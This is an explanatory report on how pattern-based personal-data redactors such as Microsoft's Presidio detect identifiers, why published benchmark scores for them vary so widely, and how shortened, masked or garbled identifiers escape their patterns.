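# How well pattern-based redaction of personal data holds up across languages, formats and paraphrase

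## How does a pattern-based redactor find personal data?

Redacting personal data means removing details that show whom a text concerns. Organisations that handle text in bulk mostly use software for this, and one common kind, the pattern-based redactor, removes strings that match set patterns, such as the format of a phone number. It usually also uses a trained model to find names and places. The industry calls what it removes personally identifiable information (PII). In practice, PII covers less than "personal data" does under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines the term as any information relating to an identifiable person.

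Companies run these tools on their application logs and on prompts before sending the prompts to an outside language model. Model developers run them on training data, and researchers run them on datasets they plan to release. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) reports that its teams have used one such tool, Presidio, at companies that wanted to connect their systems to language models but had strict rules on data sharing, though it adds that the tool "isn't foolproof". Microsoft promotes Presidio for automated protection across whole data pipelines and AI workflows. Vendors and users often describe the output of these tools as anonymous or compliant with privacy law. Whether it is depends first on what kinds of detail the software can find.

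### Direct, quasi- and contextual identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a passport number, an email address or (usually) a full name, identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a date of birth, is a fact that many people share but that can single someone out when combined with other facts. A contextual identifier is a description in ordinary words that identifies someone only to a reader who has, or can find, other information. For example, "the surgeon who operated on the mayor" contains no name, but the hospital's staff know who it is, and a stranger may find out from the local newspaper.

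Pattern-based redactors are designed to find direct identifiers. They also catch some quasi-identifiers, because dates and place names take recognisable forms, but they have no mechanism for detecting contextual identifiers.

### Presidio, step by step

Presidio is an open-source redactor from Microsoft that appears in many of the tests in later sections. It consists of an analyser, which finds personal data and scores each item between 0 and 1, and an anonymiser, which replaces those items.

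The analyser first passes the text through spaCy, a general-purpose language-processing library. spaCy splits the text into words, reduces each word to its dictionary form and tags names. A set of recognisers then searches the text, each for one or a few types of personal data.

Most recognisers rest on regular expressions, or regexes: written rules for the shape of a string. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, which prints the source code, gives this one for the US Social Security number (SSN), the nine-digit number that Americans use for tax and benefits:

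`\b([0-9]{3})[- .]([0-9]{2})[- .]([0-9]{4})\b`

The pattern for a US Social Security number matches three digits, a separator, two digits, a separator and four digits, with a word boundary at either end. The separator can be a hyphen, a space or a full stop. Every pattern has a starting score, which is 0.5 for this one. Nine digits with no separators also match, but only at 0.05, because many other numbers are nine digits long. The pattern for a US passport number matches the same nine digits, also at 0.05. A programmer set these scores by hand, with labels such as "very weak" and "medium", so they are not measured probabilities.

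Some identifiers have a checksum, a calculation on their digits that most mistyped or random numbers fail. Payment cards use the Luhn check. For a 16-digit card, it doubles the first digit and every second digit after it, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten. Microsoft's example card number, 4095-2609-9393-4932, passes because the doubled digits give 53 and the rest give 37, for a total of 90. Presidio gives a match that passes its check a score of 1.0, whatever its starting score, and gives one that fails a score of 0 and discards it.

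Social Security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio's recogniser can only reject numbers that look wrong: all nine digits the same, a middle or final group of zeros, two different separators, or an opening of 000 or 666. It also rejects a few well-known samples, including 123-45-6789. This can mislead people trying out the tool, because Presidio is designed to leave the most obvious fake number in the text. Microsoft's own blog post on data pipelines uses the same number to illustrate redaction.

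Presidio then looks for trigger words near the match. Each recogniser can have a list of words that make its type of data more likely. For the Social Security number, the list is "social", "security", "ssn", "ssns" and "ssid". If one of them is among the five words before the match, Presidio adds 0.35 to the score, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. In an example from an official Microsoft notebook, the pattern for a US zip code (any five digits) starts at 0.01, and the word "zip" shortly before it raises the score to 0.4. Microsoft describes the mechanism there as covering words before or after the match, but by default Presidio checks none after it, so the number in "912-34-5678 is my social" gets no increase. According to a comment in the code, the programmers removed "ssn#" and "ss#" from the list because the word-matching step cannot handle the # sign.

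Names and places have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with spaCy's named-entity recognition (NER), a trained model that labels spans of text as a person, a place, an organisation and so on. By default, every label gets a score of 0.85, however clear or doubtful the case. Given the sentence "I suspect Professor Plum, in the Dining Room, with the candlestick" in Microsoft's notebook, the model correctly tags "Plum" as a person but wrongly tags "the Dining Room" as a location. Both labels score 0.85, so no threshold can keep the correct one and remove the wrong one.

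Several recognisers may match the same text. If the matches are of the same type, the analyser drops any that lies inside another with an equal or higher score. The anonymiser resolves conflicts between types, using rules set out in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*. If two matches cover exactly the same characters, it keeps the one with the higher score. If one lies inside the other, it keeps the longer one, even if its score is lower. If they only partly overlap, it replaces both, so "George Washington Square Park" can come out as `<PERSON><LOCATION>`. These rules cannot extend a match that is too short, so if the model tags only "Inigo" in "Inigo Montoya", the surname stays in the text.

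The analyser drops results that score below a threshold, which is 0 by default. Presidio therefore returns every hit, however low its score, including a nine-digit order number that scores 0.05. Raising the threshold removes such false matches but can also let real personal data through. At 0.5, Presidio still redacts a hyphenated Social Security number with no trigger word nearby, but it misses the same number without hyphens, even directly after "ssn", because the base score of 0.05 plus 0.35 for the trigger word comes to only 0.40.

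In the last step, the anonymiser by default replaces each value with the name of its type, for example `<PHONE_NUMBER>`. It can also delete the value, cover some of its characters with asterisks, replace it with a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the value) or encrypt it. Presidio includes a function that lets anyone with the key restore an encrypted value.

### One message from start to finish

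Suppose a ferry company receives this invented message and redacts it before passing it to a language model:

> Hello, my name is Dana Whitlock and my email is dana.whitlock@example.com. My social security number is 912-34-5678. I'm the captain of the ferry that ran aground outside the harbour, and nobody has answered my letters.

The table follows each identifying detail through the default settings, assuming that the name tagger does its job.

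| Text | Found by | Starting score | After validity check | After trigger words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitlock | Name tagger | 0.85 | No check | 0.85 | `<PERSON>` |
| dana.whitlock@example.com | Email pattern | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` |
| 912-34-5678 | Social Security pattern | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | `<US_SSN>` |
| the captain of the ferry that ran aground | Nothing | – | – | – | Unchanged |

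The email address scores 1.0 because its domain ends in a real suffix, .com, which is all the code checks. The Social Security number gets its extra 0.35 from the words "social" and "security". The number belongs to nobody, because the US government issues no Social Security numbers that begin with 9, but Presidio has no rule to reject them. Published output from the tool shows the same scores. For the sentence "Contact Alice at alice@example.com", the software company deepset reports 0.85 for the name and 1.0 for the address. A log in Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* shows a name at 0.85, the payment card above rising from 0.3 to 1.0, and a phone number rising from 0.5 to 0.85 because of the word "phone".

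The language model therefore receives this:

> Hello, my name is `<PERSON>` and my email is `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`. My social security number is `<US_SSN>`. I'm the captain of the ferry that ran aground outside the harbour, and nobody has answered my letters.

Every step worked as intended, but anyone who followed the accident can still tell from the job description who wrote the message. The description contains no digits, no @ sign and no proper name, so no recogniser matches it. Changing the threshold makes no difference, because the phrase never gets a score. The log doesn't help either. Microsoft warns that it shows only why Presidio detected something, not why it missed something, so an operator who reads the log for this message sees three correct hits.

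### What rests on patterns and what rests on the model

The following table condenses Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* and adds, from the source code, that the name tagger helps find dates and has a role in the "custom logic" listed for people and places. The full list also has identifiers from ten other countries.

| Identifier | How Presidio finds it |
|---|---|
| Payment card number | Pattern and checksum |
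| International bank account number, Bitcoin address | Pattern, trigger words and checksum |
| Email address, web address | Pattern, trigger words and a check on the domain |
| US Social Security, passport, driving licence and bank account numbers | Pattern and trigger words |
| Phone number | Pattern, trigger words and custom code |
| Date | Pattern and trigger words, and also the name tagger |
| Person, place, nationality, religious or political group | Name tagger |

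Patterns and the name tagger fail for different reasons. A pattern misses an identifier when the string departs from the expected shape, or when nobody has written a pattern for that type. A programmer can predict these misses by reading the code and can often fix them by adding a line. The name tagger misses a name when the name or the sentence around it differs too much from its training text. Nobody can predict these misses from the code, so developers have to test the tagger on labelled text to find them, then train it further or switch to another model.

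The separation is incomplete because the trigger-word step relies on spaCy for the dictionary forms of the words it compares. A poor language model can therefore lower the score of a well-formed number. Presidio still redacts the number at the default threshold of 0, but may not at a higher threshold.

Microsoft Purview, a commercial service that checks company documents and email for leaks, also combines a number pattern with nearby keywords. It has three confidence levels for a Social Security number: high if the number has its usual formatting, medium if it does not, and low if it matches the pattern for the newer, randomised series. All three require a keyword within 300 characters, a far wider window than Presidio's five words. Presidio flags a well-formatted number even with no keyword nearby, a case Purview's definition does not cover.

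### Other families of detector

The tests that follow also cover three other kinds of software. Fine-tuned taggers are language models, usually small ones, that developers have trained further on text with the personal data marked. They work like spaCy's name tagger but learn privacy-specific categories, such as account numbers or street addresses, and can use the whole sentence to recognise them. Their categories are fixed during training.

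GLiNER models take category names as input along with the text. A user can ask for "passport number" or "job title" without retraining, and the model returns the spans that fit, each with a score.

An LLM redactor is a large language model instructed to find, mask or rewrite personal data. It is the only one of these detectors that can rewrite a sentence. Its instructions can also cover phrases like the one about the ferry captain, but how well it handles them needs to be tested.

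Presidio can now host the other families, so the boundaries between them have become less clear. Its source code includes a recogniser for GLiNER, which ignores guesses that score below 0.30. The package page for version 2.2.362, released on 15 March, describes an optional add-on that sends the text to a language model, either on the user's own machine or in Microsoft's cloud (Presidio, 2026). The project's code repository describes Presidio as a library for users to adapt, not a finished service. A test result for "Presidio" therefore means little unless the reader knows which recognisers were switched on. In this report, "Presidio" means the patterns plus a spaCy tagger unless the text states otherwise.

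### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers compare detectors by running them on text in which people have already marked the personal data, then counting correct flags, false flags and misses. Suppose a batch of messages contains 20 marked items, and the tool flags 18 strings. If 15 of those are marked items and 3 are harmless, like "the Dining Room", the tool has missed 5 items.

- Recall is the share of the personal data present that the tool finds: 15 of 20, or 75%.
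- Precision is the share of what the tool flags that is in fact personal data: 15 of 18, or 83%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.79.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. F1 gives both the same weight, which suits a search engine better than a redactor. Recall matters more for privacy because a missed name may expose someone, whereas removing a harmless word makes the text only slightly less useful. Even a redactor with high recall misses some personal data. Microsoft warns on the *Presidio* home page that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and advises users to add other protections.

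All three measures also depend on what the annotators chose to mark as personal data. If they mark only the name, email address and Social Security number in Dana Whitlock's message, recall is 100%. If they also mark the job description, recall falls to 75%, even though the redacted text and the chance that a reader recognises the captain stay the same.

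## Why do benchmark scores for the same tool differ so much?

Published F1 scores for PII detectors run from below 0.14 to above 0.95. Some detectors are better than others, but a single detector's scores also vary widely. Presidio scored 0.1385 in *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), while its default version scored between 0.273 and 0.497 on the eight datasets in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026). Privacy Filter, a fine-tuned tagger that OpenAI offers as a free download, is at the top of the range. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, by OpenAI's own staff (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), reports a score of 0.960, but Uppala measured 0.855 on a sample of the same dataset and 0.453 on a set of legal questions.

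| Detector | Tested by | Test text | What counts as a match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Jha | PIIBench | Exact span and type | 0.14 |
| Presidio | Uppala | Medical questions | Exact span | 0.27 |
| Presidio | Uppala | AI4Privacy | Exact span | 0.43 |
| Privacy Filter | Uppala | Medical questions | Exact span | 0.46 |
| Privacy Filter | Uppala | AI4Privacy | Exact span | 0.86 |
| Privacy Filter | de Bourcy and colleagues | AI4Privacy | Exact span | 0.93 |
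| Privacy Filter | de Bourcy and colleagues | AI4Privacy | Each token separately | 0.96 |

### Which categories count

PIIBench, published in April 2026, merges ten public datasets, including news articles, Wikipedia sentences, invented customer records and US company filings. Jha, an independent researcher, mapped the datasets' 80 or more label names to 48 common types and tested eight detectors on 1,398 records containing 3,383 labelled mentions. Presidio performed best, with 15% precision and 13% recall.

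Of those mentions, 873 are financial-reporting tags from the company filings, for items such as revenue and earnings per share. These are hardly personal data, and Presidio has no recogniser for them, so it missed them all. The labels also include company names, times of day and a "miscellaneous" class from the news datasets. In Jha's breakdown, Presidio scored above zero on only five types: places, people, dates, email addresses and Social Security numbers. These five types account for 1,248 mentions, so finding every one would have given a recall of only 37%.

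Removing the 873 financial tags would raise the score only slightly, with recall going from 13% to 17% and F1 from 0.14 to 0.16. This estimate is based on the published precision and recall, which imply about 430 correct hits among some 2,825 flags. Leaving out the filings might help more, because some of Presidio's false flags are probably in them, but the published figures do not show how many.

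Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the scoring rule. A hit counted only if its start, end and type all matched the label. Some of the source datasets label first names and surnames separately, and PIIBench renames both labels "person". If "Dana" and "Whitlock" are labelled separately, Presidio's single span "Dana Whitlock" matches neither, so a complete redaction counts as two misses and a false alarm. The "person" type also includes gender, age, height and eye colour, which a name tagger does not look for.

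The oddest result is Presidio's score of 0.13 on email addresses, whose format is one of the easiest to match. A fault in how the test aligns each tool's output with the labels is a more likely explanation than a failure to find the addresses. Presidio also scored zero on international bank account numbers. It has a recogniser for them, although Jha wrote in the notes that it doesn't cover them. Jha matched each tool's categories to the benchmark's with a hand-made table, and a gap in that table could also produce a zero.

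A month later, *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (Jha, 2026) corrected the benchmark. The original version used misread labels from one source dataset and included too little of that dataset. On the rerun, with 5,000 records and 82 types, Presidio scored about the same as before, at 0.1421, but fell to third place. SpanMarker BERT, a general name tagger, rose from 0.0877 to 0.1723 and moved into first place. A model that Jha trained on the benchmark's training portion reached 0.6476. Even that model scored only 0.64 on email addresses, which strengthens the suspicion about the labels.

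PIIBench shows that Presidio, as installed, covers only a few of the categories that dataset builders call PII, but not that it leaves 87% of the personal data in a text unredacted. Jha advises readers to look at the results for each type rather than rely on the overall F1.

### Exact and partial matches

The effect of the matching rule is clearest when researchers score the same output under two rules. De Bourcy and colleagues ran Privacy Filter on CredData, a collection of program code containing passwords and keys. Its F1 was 0.842 when scored token by token (a token is a word or part of one), but 0.617 when each detection had to match the labelled span exactly. The model had found most of the secrets but often started or stopped a few characters away from the label.

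Neither exact matching nor token matching suits redaction well. Exact matching gives a tool no credit for removing "Ms Whitlock" when the label covers only "Whitlock", although nothing has leaked. Token matching gives half credit for removing only "Dana" from "Dana Whitlock", although the surname is still there. It also gives a long street address more weight than a short name.

People disagree about boundaries as well. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) examines annotators' work on prompts from 13 locales, focusing on disagreements about an item's type and where it starts and ends. An exact-match score therefore penalises a detector for some choices that trained annotators disagree on.

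### Missing and doubtful labels

Many published scores come from two datasets of invented text. AI4Privacy has several multilingual releases named after their approximate sizes, such as 300k and 500k. Researchers use different releases, so two scores "on AI4Privacy" may be based on different texts. Nvidia's Nemotron-PII has 100,000 records covering about 50 industries, with labels for more than 55 types of data.

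The labels in AI4Privacy are incomplete. When Privacy Filter flagged text that the 300k release had not labelled, de Bourcy and colleagues used a larger OpenAI model to check whether a label was missing. The model found about 10,000 missing labels, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 that they checked. Once the team stopped counting these spans as errors, Privacy Filter's token F1 rose from 0.960 to 0.974.

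This correction could only raise the score, because it re-examined only the model's apparent false alarms. The team also tried to review the apparent misses, but left those labels unchanged because the larger model agreed with human reviewers on them only 85% of the time. Even the 0.960 comes from labels the team had already cleaned with a set of rules. That cleaning may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's exact-span score of 0.926 and Uppala's 0.855.

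In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026), Hsu and Berlin of Cisco relabelled the complete test sets from the AI4Privacy 500k release and Nemotron-PII. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier and had a language model, GPT-5 Mini, apply them. Under these definitions, an ambiguous string counts as a passport number only if something in the text points to a passport.

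In five AI4Privacy categories (payment cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers), between 59% and 86% of the positive examples lost their label. One such example was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which AI4Privacy labels as containing a passport number. A word that names the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that kept their label and in 0.24% of those that lost it.

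Hsu and Berlin then scored the same output from each detector against both sets of labels.

| Detector | Identifier and dataset | Recall, new labels | Recall, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's model | Social security number, AI4Privacy | 92.3% | 23.7% |
| Nvidia's GLiNER | Social security number, AI4Privacy | 49.4% | 12.6% |
| Fastino's GLiNER2 | Passport number, AI4Privacy | 82.5% | 19.7% |
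| Nvidia's GLiNER | IP address, Nemotron-PII | 72.1% | 99.5% |

The largest score shift was 69 percentage points, even though no model or threshold changed. Nvidia's result for IP addresses moved in the opposite direction because the new labels added items. Nemotron-PII labels a web address such as `http://192.168.1.100:8080` only as a URL, while the Cisco definitions also count the IP address inside it. Nvidia had trained its detector on Nemotron-PII, and the detector seems to have learned to leave out these IP addresses too.

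The new labels are also open to dispute. Hsu and Berlin gave a sample of the removed AI4Privacy labels to two other language models, which agreed with the removal in only 68% and 72% of cases. One disputed example was a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, with no explanatory text nearby. The stricter definitions are fairer to a detector, which cannot identify an unexplained string, but they are less useful for estimating exposure, because people do send passport numbers without writing "passport". Cisco's model also had an advantage under the new labels, since its training data followed the same definitions. In comparisons that did not include Presidio, it had the highest recall in 11 of 14 under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

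### How many false alarms the tester allows

A detector can raise its recall by flagging more text, so recall figures are comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. Benchmark texts are poorly suited to measuring that rate because nearly all contain personal data, whereas most real messages contain none. Hsu and Berlin therefore set their thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a collection that users had agreed to share. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of the conversations, or about 100.

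That limit needs to be strict because personal data is rare in ordinary chats. By the Cisco labels, about 410 of the 100,000 conversations contain a phone number. If a detector catches 90% of these and raises 100 false alarms, about four in five of its flags are correct. If it raises 500 false alarms, more than half of its flags are wrong.

The choice of limit strongly affects recall. When Hsu and Berlin relaxed it from 0.1% to 0.5%, GLiNER2's recall on AI4Privacy payment cards rose from 56.8% to 81.5%. Presidio's default threshold of 0 sets no such limit, so recall figures for default Presidio and those from the Cisco study come from very different ways of running a detector.

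### Invented text and vendors' own tests

Invented text has regularities that real text lacks. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports several in identifiers made up by language models: digits in sequence, phone numbers with the fictional 555 exchange, log entries exactly on the hour, and the same few surnames. It reports these patterns in many other benchmarks as well. A detector trained on one part of such a dataset can learn these patterns and then score well on the rest.

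A model can score well on a dataset after training on a small number of its examples. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, a general multilingual model, on 500 examples from AI4Privacy, and its F1 on that dataset reached 0.888, higher than Privacy Filter's 0.855. De Bourcy and colleagues raised Privacy Filter's token F1 on SPY, a set of invented medical and legal questions, from 0.545 to 0.962 by training it on a tenth of the data.

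SPY labels only the personal details of the person asking the question. Before the extra training, Privacy Filter lost precision partly because it also flagged other people mentioned in the text, such as a relative or an opponent in a lawsuit, whose names a redactor should usually remove too. Some of the gain from that training therefore came from learning SPY's labelling rule, and a company that wants everyone's name removed would be worse off with the higher-scoring version.

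Vendors who test on their own data control the text, the labels and the categories. In *The Specialization Gap*, Thaine (2025) compared the redactor of her company, Private AI, with Presidio and services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on about 45,000 words. She reports that the general-purpose products missed between 13.8% and 46.5% of the personal data, and her company's product between 0.2% and 7%. The comparison dates from October 2024 and uses only the categories that each rival supports, which is fairer than PIIBench's approach. But the results page includes neither the test text nor the labels, so outsiders cannot check from it whether the labels follow the same conventions as Private AI's training data. Even the worst figure for a rival implies a recall of 53.5%, four times what PIIBench found for Presidio.

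### RedactionBench

Brynjólfsson and colleagues at the network company A10 Networks released RedactionBench in June 2026. Of its 200 documents, 101 come from real sources, such as tax forms, leases and medical notes, with invented details filled in. The documents are up to ten pages long and far denser than earlier test data, with a median of 108 labelled items per document, compared with 3 in AI4Privacy and 7 in Nemotron-PII.

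The annotators, helped by language models, divided the items into two groups. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual items may or may not need removal, depending on who will read the document. The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, works character by character and ignores the type that a tool assigns:

`R-Score = coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-positive penalties)`

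Suppose a document has ten mandatory items. A tool removes eight completely, removes half the characters of another and misses the last, so its coverage is 8.5. It also removes half of a contextual phrase, which adds a penalty of 0.5, and parts of two harmless passages, which add 1 each. The R-Score is 8.5 / (10 + 0.5 + 2), or 0.68. Removing the contextual phrase completely, or leaving it alone, would usually have added no penalty. Removing an entire harmless passage between two items adds a penalty of 2, unless the passage is shorter than three characters.

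The researchers tested 35 models, but not Presidio. Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mean score, 0.71. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best GLiNER model 0.47. On a subset of 48 documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.81, compared with a human score of 0.77. The human score is based on the majority decision for each character among many participants, who were not professional redactors.

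In the same study, 85 participants, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless passages alone. They disagreed more about the contextual items. On average they redacted only 47.7% of these, but some participants removed all of them and others hardly any, so the average mostly reflects a mix of these two approaches.

With so little agreement, labels cannot show which contextual redactions are correct, and the R-Score does not assess this. The score can therefore miss privacy risks. If the annotators marked the ferry captain's job description as contextual, a tool that left it in the text would lose no points. The benchmark does not test whether a reader could work out who a document concerns, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues leave to a future version.

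### From recall to whole documents

Recall is an average over identifiers, so it does not directly show how many documents are fully redacted. If a tool catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all n identifiers in a document with probability rⁿ. At 95% recall, a document with ten identifiers is fully redacted about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). At 99% recall, the figure is about 90%.

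| Recall | 3 identifiers | 7 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 108 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% | 90% |

The columns for 3, 7 and 108 identifiers use the median number of labelled items per document in AI4Privacy, Nemotron-PII and RedactionBench, respectively. The last column is a worst case because not every labelled item in RedactionBench needs to be redacted. Even so, a tool whose recall looks safe on short benchmark texts can miss at least one identifier in most long documents.

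In practice, misses cluster in certain kinds of document and around certain people rather than occurring independently. In Brynjólfsson and colleagues' tests, Privacy Filter had a mean R-Score of 0.78 on academic documents and 0.23 on computer logs. The R-Score also penalises excess redaction, so the gap does not reflect misses alone, but it is wide enough to suggest that errors are unevenly spread. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may be more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data. If it misses a name once, it may well miss it throughout the document.

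Who bears the risk depends on whether the misses cluster in a few documents. A tool with 95% recall, run on 100 documents with ten identifiers each, misses 50 of the 1,000 identifiers. If the misses are independent, about 40 documents leak something, usually a single item. If the misses all fall in five documents, those five are not redacted at all and the other 95 are fully redacted. Recall is 95% in both cases, but in the second a few people, perhaps those with uncommon names, get no protection.

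### How many identifiers a test needs

A small test cannot establish very high recall, even if the tool misses nothing. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent identifiers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 identifiers, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1%. A single miss raises that bound to about 1.6%. With no misses, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 identifiers.

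Sampling error also affects the score for each type of identifier, and many benchmarks contain few examples of the types that matter most. The original PIIBench test had 16 Social Security numbers. A tool that found all 16 could still miss as many as 17% of them in general. OpenAI's reviewers checked 100 labels and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These bounds assume that the tool catches or misses each mention independently, so repeated mentions of the same person weaken them too. If a test contains 300 mentions of 30 people, and the tool tends to catch or miss a given person's name every time, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 300. Thirty trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%.

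## What happens when an identifier is shortened, masked or garbled?

Most benchmark records contain identifiers in full. In real text, people sign with initials, banks print only the last four digits of an account number, callers read numbers aloud, and scanning software mistakes a 1 for an I. A human reader can usually still recognize the identifier, but a regex matches only the patterns its author specified.

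### One pattern and twelve ways to write a number

The invented number in Dana Whitlock's message was 912-34-5678. This table shows what happens when other versions of it meet Presidio's main Social Security pattern:

`\b([0-9]{3})[- .]([0-9]{2})[- .]([0-9]{4})\b`

| Change | Text | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | `912 34 5678` | Yes | The pattern allows a space |
| JSON field | `"ssn":"912-34-5678"` | Yes | A quotation mark ends a word |
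| Web address | `?ssn=912-34-5678` | Yes | So does an equals sign |
| Web address, encoded spaces | `?ssn=912%2034%205678` | No | `%20` is not a separator |
| Log entry | `ssn_912-34-5678` | No | An underscore counts as part of a word |
| En dashes | `912–34–5678` | No | The pattern allows only hyphens |
| Spaced hyphens | `912 - 34 - 5678` | No | Three characters separate the groups |
| Line break | `912-34-` / `5678` | No | A hyphen and a break separate the groups |
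| Scanning error | `9I2-34-5678` | No | The second character is a capital I |
| Words | `nine one two ...` | No | There are no digits |
| Masked | `***-**-5678` | No | Five digits are missing |
| Last four | `5678` | No | Five digits are missing |

Other parts of Presidio may catch some of these by accident. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) reports that Presidio tagged standalone numbers such as "6574" as dates, so a redactor may remove the last four digits of a Social Security number but label them as a date. A date pattern is unlikely to match a bare "6574", so the tag probably came from the name tagger.

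An intact number can also be separated from its trigger word. In a spreadsheet exported as text, the heading "Social Security number" appears once, and most of the numbers under it are more than five words away. At any threshold above 0.5, Presidio then leaves even correctly hyphenated numbers in the text. Microsoft's *Example 6* addresses this for structured data by having the programmer pass the column name to Presidio with each value, so that Presidio treats the name as a trigger word.

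A shortened identifier can still point to one person. If an identifier's last four digits are random, about 95% of the staff in a company of 500 will have four digits that no colleague shares. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals treat records as de-identified once they have removed a set list of identifiers. According to a summary of the official guidance on JD Supra, a legal news site, a dataset with patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers does not qualify.

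### What a looser pattern costs

A pattern that accepts more variants of an identifier will also match more harmless strings. The simplest way to loosen a Social Security number pattern is to make the separators optional, so that any nine digits match. Validity rules exclude few of these strings. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives the valid ranges as 001 to 899 (except 666) for the first group, 01 to 99 for the middle group and 0001 to 9999 for the last. That allows 898 × 99 × 9,999 numbers, or about 889 million of the one billion possible strings, so a random nine-digit order number has an 89% chance of looking valid. By comparison, a random 16-digit number has only a 10% chance of passing the Luhn check for payment cards.

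Nightfall, which sells leak-detection software, tells its customers that more than 90% of nine-digit numbers are typically false positives. Page layout can also cause false positives. Symantec's *ZIP+4 codes detected as Social Security Numbers* warns that its detector may mistake a nine-digit postal code for a Social Security number when a PDF breaks the code at the hyphen.

Allowing for scanning errors is even riskier, because the pattern can then match ordinary words. Relativity's *Regular expression examples*, a help page for document-redaction software, has patterns for French and British phone numbers that accept the letters O, I, l, Z, E, A, S and B in place of digits. If a programmer added those letters to the Social Security pattern and the search ignored case, the pattern would match "Ali is also", which uses only those letters, in groups of three, two and four. Relativity's pattern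 for German phone numbers matches any run of 11 letters and digits whose second, third and tenth characters are digits, so it would match an order code such as X24ORDERS7B.

Cleaning the text first avoids some of these false alarms. A program can change en dashes to hyphens and "nine one two" to 912, then run the strict pattern on the result. The program has to record where each character came from, or it will redact the wrong part of the original. Cleaning cannot recover missing digits, and a pattern loose enough to catch an identifier shortened to four digits would also match every four-digit year.

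Checksums reduce false alarms but make a detector more likely to miss numbers that contain errors. A card number with exactly one wrong digit always fails the Luhn check, which requires a total that is a multiple of ten. If a scanner reads the final 2 of Microsoft's example card, 4095-2609-9393-4932, as a 7, the total rises from 90 to 95 and Presidio discards the match. The misread number is still sensitive because anyone who suspects a single error has only 16 candidates to try, one for each digit position.

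### REDACT

Few benchmarks record whether an identifier is complete. At the software company ServiceNow, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built one that does. It has 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 324,078 labelled mentions of 51 types. Each label includes a disclosure form:

- "Complete" means the full value, such as "John Smith".
- "Partial" covers initials and fragments, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number.
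- "Obfuscated" covers masks such as "[NAME]", as well as strings with simulated scanning errors.

A second label puts the mention in a high, medium or low sensitivity tier. A third separates real disclosures from hypothetical ones.

The team controlled nine properties of the records: subject area, file format, difficulty, length, density of personal data, language, mixing of languages, distance between identifiers, and which identifiers appear together. Testing every combination would take 10,886,400 records, so the team planned a much smaller set in which every pair of values, such as Hindi and log entries, occurs at least once. A language model wrote each planned record, and a program located each labelled string in the text. After filtering, 98.2% of the pairs remained.

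Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 per language. They counted a detection if it overlapped a labelled mention of the same type.

| Detector | F1 | Recall, high-sensitivity tier |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio found 23% of complete mentions, 2% of partial ones and 7% of obfuscated ones. The two large language models found far more of the partial mentions (78% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 84% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6), but they too had more trouble with obfuscated ones.

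Presidio's recall is low even on complete mentions, so altered strings don't explain much of its failure. Many of the 51 types are outside its default list, and only 40 of the 1,000 records are in English, the language it supports by default. The way names are labelled probably lowers recall further, as in PIIBench. REDACT labels every full name three times (as a full name, a given name and a family name), so a detector that removes all of it may get credit for only one mention.

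The high-sensitivity result also mostly reflects which types Presidio covers. Presidio has no default recogniser for at least five of the nine types in that tier: sexual orientation, trade union membership, criminal record, medical information and allergies. The instructions to the language models covered all 51 types. Vats and colleagues caution that religion and health may also be easier to spot in generated text, where they often appear as distinctive words.

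The sensitivity labels are less reliable than the others. Two annotators who checked 510 mentions agreed on the tier 90.5% of the time, but kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, which happens when annotators put nearly every mention in the same tier. Kappa can then be low even if they rarely disagree. Disagreement over about a tenth of the labels could not produce a gap as wide as the one between 7% and 77%, so missing types are a much better explanation.

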